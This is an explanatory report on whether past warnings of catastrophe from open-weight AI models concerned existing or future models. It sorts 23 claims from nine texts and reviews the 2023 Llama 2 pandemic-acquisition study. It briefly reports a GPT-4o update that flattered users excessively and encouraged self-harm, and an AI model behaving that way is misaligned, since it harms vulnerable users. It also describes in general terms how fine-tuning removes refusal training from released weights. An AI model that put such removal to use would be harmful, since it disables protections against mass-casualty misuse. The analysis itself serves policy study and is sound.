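# Did warnings of catastrophe from open-weight AI concern existing models or future ones?

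## What is an open-weight model, and what kinds of warning can be made about one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on computers their developers control, and people can use them only through the developers' interfaces. Since 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the parameters of its text generator GPT-2, researchers, companies and officials have warned that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe, especially mass-casualty biological attacks and large cyberattacks. Critics now say those warnings proved wrong, while defenders reply that they were about more capable future models. To judge between them, we need to know what publishing a model changes and what kind of claim each warning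 made.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A model's parameters, usually called its weights, are numbers learned in training. They map an input such as a question to an output such as an answer, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts their usual size at under 256 gigabytes, small enough for people to pass around without a trace. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, but someone leaked the weights within about a week.

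Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but anyone can download an open-weight model for free. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for tasks such as drafting legal documents or working in a minority language. Outside researchers can study its internals, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. These large benefits come from the same freedom to modify the model that worries people who warn of catastrophe.

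"Open source" strictly means more than open weights, and most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. In many of the warnings, "open source" nonetheless means any model that people can download, as it does for Seger and colleagues.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model has over 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down,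 which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again. A developer can also release a repaired version, but users choose whether to install it, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw will keep using the old one.

Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Developers of closed models usually combine several safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers, so someone running the model on their own computer can leave them out. Refusal training is built into the weights, but further training can remove it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so tamper-resistant training can only make removing them harder. People have already published thousands of text models with the refusals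 trained away. Monitoring and bans stop because the developer can no longer see who is using the model or for what.

Some obstacles to misuse remain. The largest models need expensive hardware, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. (The team comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights.) But they add that one skilled group can strip the safeguards and republish the model, after which ordinary users need no skill to misuse it. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which this filtering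 failed, and a model that never learned something dangerous may still be able to use it when a person supplies the text.

### Uplift, the frontier, the lag and capability thresholds

Much dangerous knowledge is already in textbooks or online, so a model that can recite it may add nothing. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. If one novice in a hundred would succeed with a search engine, and two in a hundred with a search engine and the model, a writer can report the uplift as one percentage point or as a doubling. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that works without the model.

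Policy writers apply the same idea to society as a whole under the name "marginal risk", the danger that a release adds to what existing technology already poses. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) examined several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found existing research insufficient to say how large the marginal risk of open models was. The danger was therefore neither proven nor ruled out. Bengio and colleagues point out that judging each release by its marginal risk can miss small increases that add up. If each of ten releases raises the novice's chance by half a percentage point over the release before it, no single release looks alarming, but together they add five points.

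The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date, so a "frontier model" in a 2023 paper is far weaker than the frontier models of 2026. Seger and colleagues avoided the word because a model can fall behind the frontier and still be dangerous, and they wanted a term that would still cover such a model.

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates run from about four months to about a year, depending on the skill and the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Forecasters can also use the lag to estimate roughly when an open-weight model will become dangerous,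 by adding the usual number of months to the date a closed model did. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, objects to treating the lag as fixed. He expects the best open models to fall further behind in overall ability, while perhaps staying close in narrow fields such as coding.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set by a developer, law or author, at which a model counts as dangerous or needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. That is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached it, and the distinction is often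 lost in later arguments.

A threshold written for closed models may also be too high for open ones. Tse and colleagues argue that filters and bans reduce some of the risk from a closed system, whereas an evaluator of open weights has to consider the most a well-resourced actor could get out of them by fine-tuning. They let the threshold depend on society's defences as well as on the model, so the same weights may be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one.

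### Present-tense, dated and conditional warnings

A present-tense warning claims that a model already released makes a serious harm possible or likely now. An invented example is "The model that appeared online last week lets anyone with a biology degree make a pandemic virus." Researchers can test this claim because the model exists. A trial would provide strong evidence against it if volunteers using the model, with its safeguards removed, got no further on a harmless stand-in for the task than volunteers using only the internet.

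Years without a catastrophe also count against such a warning, but how much they count depends on how likely the harm was said to be. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that total comes from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay counts as 30 million deaths. If the added chance is 0.3% a year, which roughly yields the total, there is about a 97% chance that ten years would pass without the models causing such a pandemic, compared with 100% if they added no danger. A decade without one would therefore be very weak evidence against the essay's estimate, but strong evidence against a warning that attacks were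 likely within months.

A dated warning says that a danger will arrive by a stated time, for instance, "By the end of 2027, terrorists will have used an open-weight model in an attack that kills thousands." If the date passes without the attack, the warning was wrong. Real warnings are seldom this definite. In 2023 Anthropic judged that language models without safeguards probably gave little help to biological misuse at the time, but that this help might become substantial "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more", as Seger and colleagues quote it. This statement is dated, but it says only "might" and concerns what models can do. An absence of attacks would therefore not refute it, while a measurement showing that models still gave no such help by 2026 would count heavily against it. Some authors do try to make predictions that can be refuted. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major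 AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine predictions that it describes as falsifiable.

A conditional warning is a claim that release would be dangerous if models reach a stated capability, with no date given. An example is "If an open-weight model can coach a novice through every step of making a pandemic virus, releasing it will lead to catastrophe." The harmlessness of weaker models is no evidence against this warning. Once a model with that capability is in circulation, a lack of uplift in trials or a long enough absence of harm would be evidence against it. Critics can also challenge the link between the capability and catastrophe in advance, for example by showing that companies that make DNA to order would catch the novice's purchase. The warning can be tested in these ways only if the author specified a capability level that somebody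 can check. If the author used a phrase like "sufficiently capable" instead, they can always answer that models are not there yet.

One document can contain more than one kind of warning, so it is safer to classify statements than authors. Seger and colleagues wrote that existing models arguably fell short of the critical threshold for the most extreme risks, and that for some highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future" the dangers of release might outweigh the benefits. They also thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. Together, these statements are a conditional warning with a rough date, but a reader who saw only the last one could easily mistake it for a forecast.

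### How bad, and when to act

Warnings also differ in severity. Seger and colleagues follow earlier work in measuring extreme harm by outcomes such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many other warnings concern scams, disinformation or fake sexual images, and some of those harms have clearly occurred. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Anyone who predicted this was right, but it does not confirm predictions of a pandemic, and the absence of a pandemic does not refute warnings about fraud.

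An author can warn about future models and still want rules now. Seger and colleagues placed the extreme danger in the future but asked for measures now, partly because developers have often discovered what a model can do only after releasing it, which is too late if the weights are open. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of timing rules an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A call for rules today is therefore poor evidence that its author thinks today's models could cause a catastrophe. The rules may well restrict today's models anyway, which is one reason the critics object.

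Writers can also predict serious harm from open-weight models without calling for restrictions. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander (2026) expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with these models. Yet he advises people worried about AI to state that prediction and take no action, because he expects governments to respond after the first serious incident. The essay that estimated 100,000 deaths a year advises those most worried about losing control of AI not to campaign against releasing such models because, it argues, the safety research they make possible probably prevents greater harm later.

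### The dispute

Critics of these warnings argue that the predicted catastrophe did not come, so new warnings deserve less trust. Lambert wrote in April 2026 that people had called open-weight models extremely dangerous at the time of GPT-2 in 2019 and again when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves of fear "came and went". Defenders answer that nobody serious predicted catastrophe from those models, and that the warnings said some later model would be too dangerous to publish. Critics reply that warners often left unclear which models they meant while asking for rules that would bind the existing ones. The argument has since moved on to newer systems. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model Z.ai had released the month before, already poses a major cyberattack risk, according to a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting in *Media Monitor*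 (2026). In late October, after a run of serious software vulnerabilities that some people were calling "Black October", Lambert published another essay, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

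## How many warnings concerned models that had already been released?

In a small sample of well-known texts, most warnings of catastrophe concerned future models. The nine public texts, from 2019 to 2025, contain 23 separate claims about the dangers of releasing a model's weights. Seven claims are about models that people could already download, and five of those concern harms such as fraud, malware and fake sexual images. The other two describe existing open-weight models as a catastrophic danger, and both come from Harris's article *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023). Eleven claims concern future models, four do not distinguish existing models from future ones, and one concerns GPT-2, which OpenAI had built but mostly withheld.

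### What counts as a claim

Each text comes from an identifiable person or body, discusses making weights public and names a serious harm. The nine texts were chosen by hand, and seven of them date from 2023, so the totals describe only these texts, not the whole debate. Several prominent warnings are missing, including the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), papers by Soice and colleagues and by Anderljung and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of open weights with nuclear weapons, the 2023 protest at Meta's offices, the Gladstone report of 2024 and the International AI Safety Report. Adding any of them could change the totals.

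Each claim counts once, even if it lists many harms from the same models or the author repeats it. "Catastrophe" means tens of thousands of deaths or comparable damage. Vague phrases like "enormous risk" also count as catastrophic, which favours the critics. A claim counts as dated even if its date is as loose as "in a few years" or "the next generation". It counts as mixed if it covers both existing and future models or leaves unclear which the author meant.

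The totals exclude claims about AI in general, even those in texts that also discuss open weights. Another reader might divide some passages into claims differently, especially in Harris's long article, so the number of texts containing each kind of claim is more reliable than the number of claims.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Critics often begin the history of failed warnings with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a text for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It mentioned biotechnology only as a field with long experience of debating what to publish. GPT-2 also sometimes made obvious mistakes,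 such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics it produced reasonable text only about half the time.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that it did not know whether it was right. It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give people time to discuss the implications before they did. In May 2019 it switched to what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions. The first version had been 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI judged that the May version carried a higher risk of misuse than the first, but a substantially lower one than the full model. As in later conditional warnings, the reasoning was that risk grows with capability, but the harms OpenAI discussed were still deception and abuse.

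Later accounts make the 2019 decision sound more drastic. Harris wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had decided it was "too dangerous" to keep releasing the weights of its GPT models, although he too said the reason was misleading content. OpenAI's announcement did not call GPT-2 catastrophic, though other people may well have done so at the time.

The clearest warning from politicians about a model in circulation came after the LLaMA leak. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They gave the example of a note from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and needing money, which LLaMA wrote after ChatGPT refused. They added that people had used Stable Diffusion, an open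 image generator, to make violent and sexual pictures, including fake pornography of real people.

The senators warned about present risks from a released model, but those risks were crime and abuse. They did not mention biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Their main complaint was that Meta had distributed LLaMA without any meaningful risk assessment, even though a leak was predictable. They acknowledged that criminals misused closed models too, and that open models could help researchers find flaws and stop a few companies from dominating AI.

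### Sutskever and Amodei on models to come

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without revealing its size, architecture or training data. The next day Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said of its earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." In the same interview, which Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy as competition. He expected that at some point it would be easy for anyone who wanted to do a great deal of harm with such models to do so, and he thought that open-sourcing made no sense for anyone who expected AI to become extremely powerful. The same week, according to Fortune (2023), he again said that the danger lay in future, more capable models.

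Sutskever gave no date for the harm, but he said that "in a few years" it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. This is a roughly dated claim, but an awkward one to count because it predicts agreement rather than an attack. Everyone could come to think open-sourcing unwise and be mistaken, or fail to notice that it had become so. Not all of OpenAI's leaders held to his view. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, Fortune (2025) reported.

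Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much more specific warning to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in July 2023, but it was mostly about AI in general. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) reports that Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the difficult steps in making biological weapons that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks. They found that the systems of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them unless developers put safeguards in place. That could let many more people carry out a large-scale attack.

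Amodei's prepared text mentions open models in only half a sentence. Even if responsible companies protected their systems, he wrote, bad actors could build their own AI, steal one, or repurpose open-source models "if powerful enough open-source models become available". He also listed "uncontrolled release" beside cybertheft as a way trained systems could reach the wrong hands. Blumenthal raised the benefits and dangers of open-source models at the hearing, according to his office. Because they were a side issue in Amodei's text, the count includes his conditional clause but leaves out his forecast of two to three years.

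Amodei's period runs from July 2025 to July 2026 and covers the best AI systems, whoever controls them. If open-weight models lag those systems by four months to a year, the matching period for open weights would run from about November 2025 to July 2027. Checking open-weight models against the original dates would test a forecast that Amodei did not make.

### Seger and colleagues on the critical threshold

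The paper by Seger and colleagues is the best evidence for the defenders. It is about the release of weights, and it discusses biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Seger and colleagues wrote that they were focusing on "forthcoming models", that existing models were arguably below the critical threshold, and that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits for most AI development. In footnote 30, attached to their recommendation that developers and governments should recognise some models as too risky to open-source, they added: "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky".

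They are less consistent about the next generation. In the same footnote, they decline to predict how risky those models will be. Yet in the main text they call it prudent to assume that the models could bring extreme risks, and in another footnote they call it prudent to expect models at Anthropic's next safety level, where misuse could be catastrophic, to start to appear in the near future.

These passages can be reconciled, because a prudent assumption is weaker than a forecast. It can be sensible to plan for a dangerous generation of models without predicting one. If that generation turns out to be harmless, the planning was not wrong, although many harmless generations in a row would suggest that the assumption overstated the danger. The wording may also differ because the paper has more than twenty authors, who state that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

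The count includes three of their claims. Two are loosely dated, one to models likely to appear in the near future and the other to the next generation. The third is the conditional claim that developers should not open-source a model if it poses significant threats that outweigh the benefits of publishing it, for instance because it can materially help people develop biological weapons.

Seger and colleagues also list harms that were already happening, including voice-cloning scams and the use of language models to write malware. Those examples concern foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) in general, and a footnote says that open-sourcing is not to blame for malicious use of AI, though it lowers the barriers. The totals therefore exclude these examples.

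The 2025 essay that estimated 100,000 deaths a year is also conditional, since it does not say that any open-weight model had reached the level of ability it describes. The uncertainty at the time was about closed models. The essay gives perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, if testers drew out its full ability, had passed the thresholds in companies' safety policies. It also argues that releasing the weights of still more capable models would probably do more harm than good once they could speed up AI research considerably or copy themselves and keep running without human help.

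### Claims about current and future models together

Some papers moved between present and future models within a few pages. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) described an exercise in which volunteers asked Meta's Llama 2, with and without its refusals, how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The title refers to future models, and the abstract concludes that releasing the weights of "future, more capable foundation models" will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. The paper also says that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open access does more harm than good, but that future models "will."

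Other sentences suggest concern about existing models. Gopal and colleagues argued that "current - and especially future - LLMs" (large language models) can help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, including a harmful one. This claim covers existing models but is modest, since making a topic easier to understand is much less than making an attack possible. In their policy discussion, they wrote that it had become clear that very large models "can easily be tuned in ways that can threaten millions of lives". They did not say whether Llama 2 was one of those models. The sentence could describe what the exercise had shown, or it could be a general point about how easily people can remove safeguards from any model, including later and more dangerous ones. Both statements count as mixed.

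A few days later, an employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where several of the team worked, published a personal response with more explicit forecasts. The employee gave better than even odds that GPT-5 would appear in 2024 and thought Meta was unlikely to have an open model at GPT-4's level that year. They expected very good public models within a few years, when anyone with a good graphics card could have the equivalent of an amoral virologist to advise them. They also thought it fairly likely that public models would make it significantly easier to cause mass harm in the same period, and expected "some troll or committed zealot" to act once it was easy enough.

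The post's author guessed that the models of 2023 added something in an exercise like this one, but would not have been very surprised to learn that they did not lower the bar at all. Yet the post ends by saying that "today" it seems plausible that someone asks a language model how to kill everyone and it walks them through creating a pandemic. "Today" could refer to when the scenario became believable or to when it could happen, so this claim is mixed too.

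### Harris on danger "as things stand today"

David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta and taught at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the only text in the sample that plainly describes existing open-weight models as a catastrophic danger. In December 2023 he wrote that "as things stand today" the power of these models, which he called "unsecured", "poses an enormous risk that we are not yet in a position to contain". The sentence clearly refers to existing models, but it does not name the harm.

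Most of Harris's detailed examples are less severe than a mass-casualty attack. He wrote that people with little technical skill "can today cause significant harm", mainly by making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. He cited an FBI report that people were using unsecured models to write malware. He also argued that personalised misinformation could have "catastrophic effects on the information ecosystem", especially on elections. Although he calls these effects catastrophic, misinformation is counted here as a lesser harm because it differs in kind from a pandemic. Readers who regard a corrupted election as a catastrophe could reasonably count it as one.

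Harris's evidence for the worst harms is weaker. One of his students had installed a version of Llama 2 without refusals on a laptop in 15 minutes, then asked it how to build a bomb and how to kill the most people with $100,000. Harris called the answers "compelling, if not fully coherent". He did not report any check on whether they were correct or any better than what a search engine would find, so the example shows how easily a user can get a model without safeguards, but not that the model would make an attack easier.

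For biological and chemical weapons, he relied on safety testers who had found significant risks in early versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models. Their results could support the conditional warning other authors were making, about open-weight models that reach the same level, but could not show that Llama 2 had already reached it.

Harris made his most specific claim about a released model in brackets, in a list of reasons why open weights are more dangerous than closed ones. He explained that a developer who discovers a vulnerability after publishing a model cannot recall the model, and gave the example that "a 'spicy' version of Llama 2 can design biological weapons". "Spicy" is the name that Gopal and colleagues gave their altered model. But they had studied whether it could help people obtain a known virus, not whether it could design a weapon, and they had written that current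 models were arguably still below the danger threshold. If Harris was relying on their study, he presented a warning about later models as a fact about one that had already been released.

The count includes this sentence as a present-tense claim of catastrophe. The sentence begins with "even if", so a more generous reading is that the discovery in brackets might be imaginary. The real model and real nickname make that unlikely, and a reader who did not know the study would have no reason to take the example as imaginary.

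Harris wrote that not all unsecured models pose a threat and that rules should distinguish between levels of risk. He thought developers should be free to publish a model once they could show that nobody could repurpose it for harm. These qualifications narrow the set of models he was worried about, but he still described a present danger, and he wanted new releases to pause in the meantime.

### The totals

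The table lists every claim in the count.

| Text | Claim | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2019 | GPT-2 has possible uses "for malicious purposes", such as fake news and phishing | Present, lesser harm |
| Sutskever in Vincent, 2023 | At some point it will be easy "to cause a great deal of harm" | Conditional |
| Sutskever in Vincent, 2023 | "In a few years" everyone will see that open-sourcing AI is unwise | Dated |
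| Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023 | People have used Stable Diffusion for "violent and sexual images" | Present, lesser harm |
| Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023 | Models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" for fraud and other crime | Present, lesser harm |
| Amodei, 2023 | Bad actors could repurpose open models "if powerful enough" ones appear | Conditional |
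| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Open-sourcing some models likely "in the near future" may do more harm than good | Dated |
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | It is "prudent to assume" that the next generation could bring extreme risks | Dated |
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | "If models are determined to pose significant threats" that outweigh the benefits, keep them closed | Conditional |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Releasing "future, more capable" models will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents | Conditional |
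| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | "Current - and especially future" models help people assess harmful ideas | Mixed |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Large models can be tuned so that they "threaten millions of lives" | Mixed |
| SecureBio employee's post, 2023 | Public models will probably lower the bar to mass harm "within the next few years" | Dated |
| SecureBio employee's post, 2023 | "Lower it enough", and someone will attempt an attack | Conditional |
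| SecureBio employee's post, 2023 | "Today" a model coaching someone through a pandemic "seems pretty plausible" | Mixed |
| Harris, 2023 | Open-weight models pose "an enormous risk" now | Present, catastrophe |
| Harris, 2023 | An altered Llama 2 "can design biological weapons" | Present, catastrophe |
| Harris, 2023 | Individuals "can today cause significant harm", mainly with sexual images | Present, lesser harm |
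| Harris, 2023 | Criminals are using open models to create "dangerous malware" | Present, lesser harm |
| Harris, 2023 | Misinformation could have "catastrophic effects" on information and elections | Present, lesser harm |
| Harris, 2023 | Open models have "the potential to facilitate" biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| Essay with the 100,000-deaths estimate, 2025 | Releasing models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would kill many people | Conditional |
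| Essay with the 100,000-deaths estimate, 2025 | Release is probably harmful on balance once models greatly speed up AI research or replicate on their own | Conditional |

The totals by kind are:

| Kind | Claims | Texts containing at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present, catastrophe | 2 of 23 | 1 of 9 |
| Present, lesser harm | 6 of 23 | 3 of 9 |
| Dated | 4 of 23 | 3 of 9 |
| Conditional | 7 of 23 | 6 of 9 |
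| Mixed | 4 of 23 | 3 of 9 |

Without the six claims about lesser harms, 17 remain, of which two are about existing models, 11 are about future ones and four are mixed. If all four mixed claims are counted as being about existing models, the total for existing models rises to six out of 17, spread over three texts. If the mixed claims are left as they are and Harris's sentence about Llama 2 is excluded as imaginary, the total falls to one out of 16. Either way, most of the catastrophic claims are about future models.

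The nine texts are also not fully independent of one another. Amodei and Sutskever both helped write the GPT-2 announcement. Gopal and colleagues cite Seger and colleagues, the SecureBio post responds to Gopal and colleagues, and Harris seems to have taken his Llama 2 example from them. The texts are therefore weaker evidence of what people who gave such warnings generally believed than nine separate opinions would be.

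### Did "nobody serious" warn about existing models?

The defence fails as a universal claim because Harris is a counterexample. It would be hard to dismiss him as a marginal figure, since he reported meeting policymakers in Washington and Brussels who were drafting AI rules, including people directly involved in President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. He said that open models were the subject they most wanted to discuss. Defenders who rely on the word "serious" need to say in advance whom it covers, because otherwise they can exclude anyone whose warning turns out to be wrong.

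The texts support a weaker version of the defence much better. Seven of the nine contain claims about catastrophe. In four of these, the 2025 essay and the texts by Sutskever, Amodei, and Seger and colleagues, every such claim that counts is about future models. Two more, by people connected with SecureBio, mix claims about future models with ambiguous ones. Only Harris's article contains a plain statement about the present. Several authors also made a point of playing down existing models. Amodei called their help unreliable, and Seger and colleagues and Gopal and colleagues both arguably placed them below the danger threshold.

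The critics are also wrong to cite GPT-2 and GPT-4 as examples of failed predictions of catastrophe. OpenAI said it was worried about GPT-2 being used for deception and abuse, and Sutskever gave competition as a bigger reason than safety for keeping GPT-4 closed. People outside this sample may have made stronger claims about both models, but a critic would need to quote them.

The two sides may remember the debate so differently because they read different types of document. All eight present-tense claims come from a company announcement, a letter by two senators and an opinion article. The research papers and Amodei's testimony place catastrophe in the future, usually with a qualifying sentence or footnote.

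## Why was the 2023 pandemic study read as a claim about Llama 2?

Three of the claims in the count come from the study by Gopal and colleagues, and two of those mix existing models with future ones. The researchers maintain that their main point was about later models, but some readers took the study as evidence that Llama 2 was already dangerous. The confusion came partly from the wording, which the researchers revised within days, and partly from the experiment, which used an existing model but could not show how much that model helped. *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a long critique by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, appeared on the forum LessWrong shortly after the study and drew replies from several people involved, including one of the study's authors.

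### The experiment

In October 2023 Gopal and colleagues gave 17 people between one and three hours each to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants' knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level. They questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. The ordinary version had Meta's refusal training, while the "Spicy" version had been trained further to remove the refusals, at a cost of about $200. Participants pretended to have bad intentions and made them as obvious as possible. They could also search the web for papers and other material that the models could not supply directly.

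The team compared the participants' chat logs with a checklist of the necessary information, which it had drawn up from public sources. The ordinary model usually refused to help, while the altered one answered. No participant obtained enough information to get the virus, though one came close. The abstract sounds more alarming because it says the altered model gave some participants "nearly all key information".

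The participants also wasted considerable time on facts and citations that the models had made up. When participants missed something important, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves to see whether it could have provided the information. They reported that the model could guide a user through the whole task in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its wrong answers. A novice, however, cannot tell which answers are wrong.

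The study had no group that used only web search. The checklist came from public sources, so an expert could find everything on it without a language model, but nobody knows how much of it these 17 people would have found with a search engine in the same time. The study therefore cannot show whether Llama 2 helped the participants, made no difference or slowed them down with its mistakes.

A comparison group with only web access would have settled less than some critics suggest. No one with the models obtained everything, so a group without them could not have done worse on that measure. The groups could have differed only in how many items each found, and with so few people the difference would have had to be large to be convincing. Still, one of the authors agreed, in the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, that the comparison would have made the study substantially more rigorous.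 The team had considered it beforehand but decided against it "for various reasons", which the author did not specify.

### What the authors changed

The authors posted a second version on 1 November 2023. The study's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum preserves the original abstract, so readers can see how they changed it.

| Passage | Original | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | The weights "of large language models" | The weights "of future large language models" |
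| Question | Will spreading weights "help future malicious actors inflict mass death"? | Will it help them "leverage more capable future models" to do so? |
| Conclusion | Releasing "advanced foundation models" will spread dangerous "knowledge" | Releasing "future, more capable foundation models" will spread dangerous "capabilities" |

The source for the original title is the forum announcement, but the paper itself seems to have had the same title. Someone who bookmarked it on 31 October, the day before the revision, saved it under the title without "future".

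The original abstract already contained the sentence "Future models will be more capable," so the concern with future models predates the criticism. However, its conclusion was about "advanced" models, and a reader who had just learned what Llama 2 told the participants could easily assume that Llama 2 was one of them. In the original question, the word "future" described the attackers rather than the models. The revised abstract is much harder to read as a claim about Llama 2.

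One of the paper's authors told a critic that they were revising it because the response had shown that the team "didn't communicate the distinction between current and future models enough". The author said the central claim was not that Llama 2 helped people more than a search engine did, though the author thought it probably did, with considerable uncertainty. In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, an author went further and agreed that a significant increase in risk from current open models "does not follow from the paper".

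At least one author was less careful elsewhere. According to a comment in the same discussion, an author had claimed that week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. When challenged, the author admitted to overreacting, but then compared the release to handing out kits for dirty nuclear bombs outside a subway station. Such behaviour should stop, the author wrote, even if nobody had died yet and only one kit in ten had correct instructions. This warning was about a model already released, but the count excludes it because it appeared in a forum comment rather than in the paper. Still, people who followed the debate online had good reason to think that the team was worried about Llama 2 itself.

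The team had also trained the altered model on virology papers, and critics had asked whether the dangerous information came from those papers rather than from Llama 2. The revision states that this training, which cost about $20, did not appear to change the model's overall performance. 1a3orn also objected to this statement, rightly, because the paper contains no experiment comparing the model with and without the training, so readers cannot check it. 1a3orn then argued that, if the statement is true, developers could safely publish models that had never been trained on virology, because nobody could easily add the knowledge later. That does not follow, because a $20 round of training on a model that had probably already been trained on a lot of virology reveals little about what an attacker with more money could teach a model that had been trained on none.

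### Kaufman's two claims

In *Public Weights?* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, the SecureBio employee whose post also appears in the count, identified the underlying problem. He thought the pandemic study was undecided between two claims. One is that publishing a model's weights is dangerous because others can easily remove the safeguards. The other is that, without safeguards, current models already help people get the key information needed to cause a pandemic.

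Kaufman thought the paper demonstrated the claim about safeguards pretty well. But he pointed out that the team could have shown that an altered model was willing and able to answer dangerous questions by asking it some. Watching 17 people work with the model makes sense only as a test of whether it helps them, and that test needs a comparison group without the model. He guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market at the time put the probability of that at only 17%.

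The paper concludes that releasing future models will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, which differs from both of these claims. The ease of removing safeguards supports part of that conclusion, because it suggests that refusal training will not protect future open-weight models either. But the conclusion also requires future models to help novices much more than the web does, and a single test of one model cannot show a trend. Giving weaker and stronger models to similar groups would have been more relevant. The paper's forecast rests mainly on the expectation that models would become more knowledgeable and make fewer mistakes. Many people shared that expectation in 2023, but it did not come from the experiment.

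1a3orn made much the same objection, writing that if the conclusion was about future models, the experiment did not matter. The author who replied called this "not an unreasonable criticism" and accepted that the team could perhaps have made its case without the experiment. The team ran it because people in policy often did not see how a language model could assist a non-expert, and a demonstration made the point clearer. This probably explains much of the misreading, because readers remembered the model used in the demonstration, Llama 2, when the point was about its successors.

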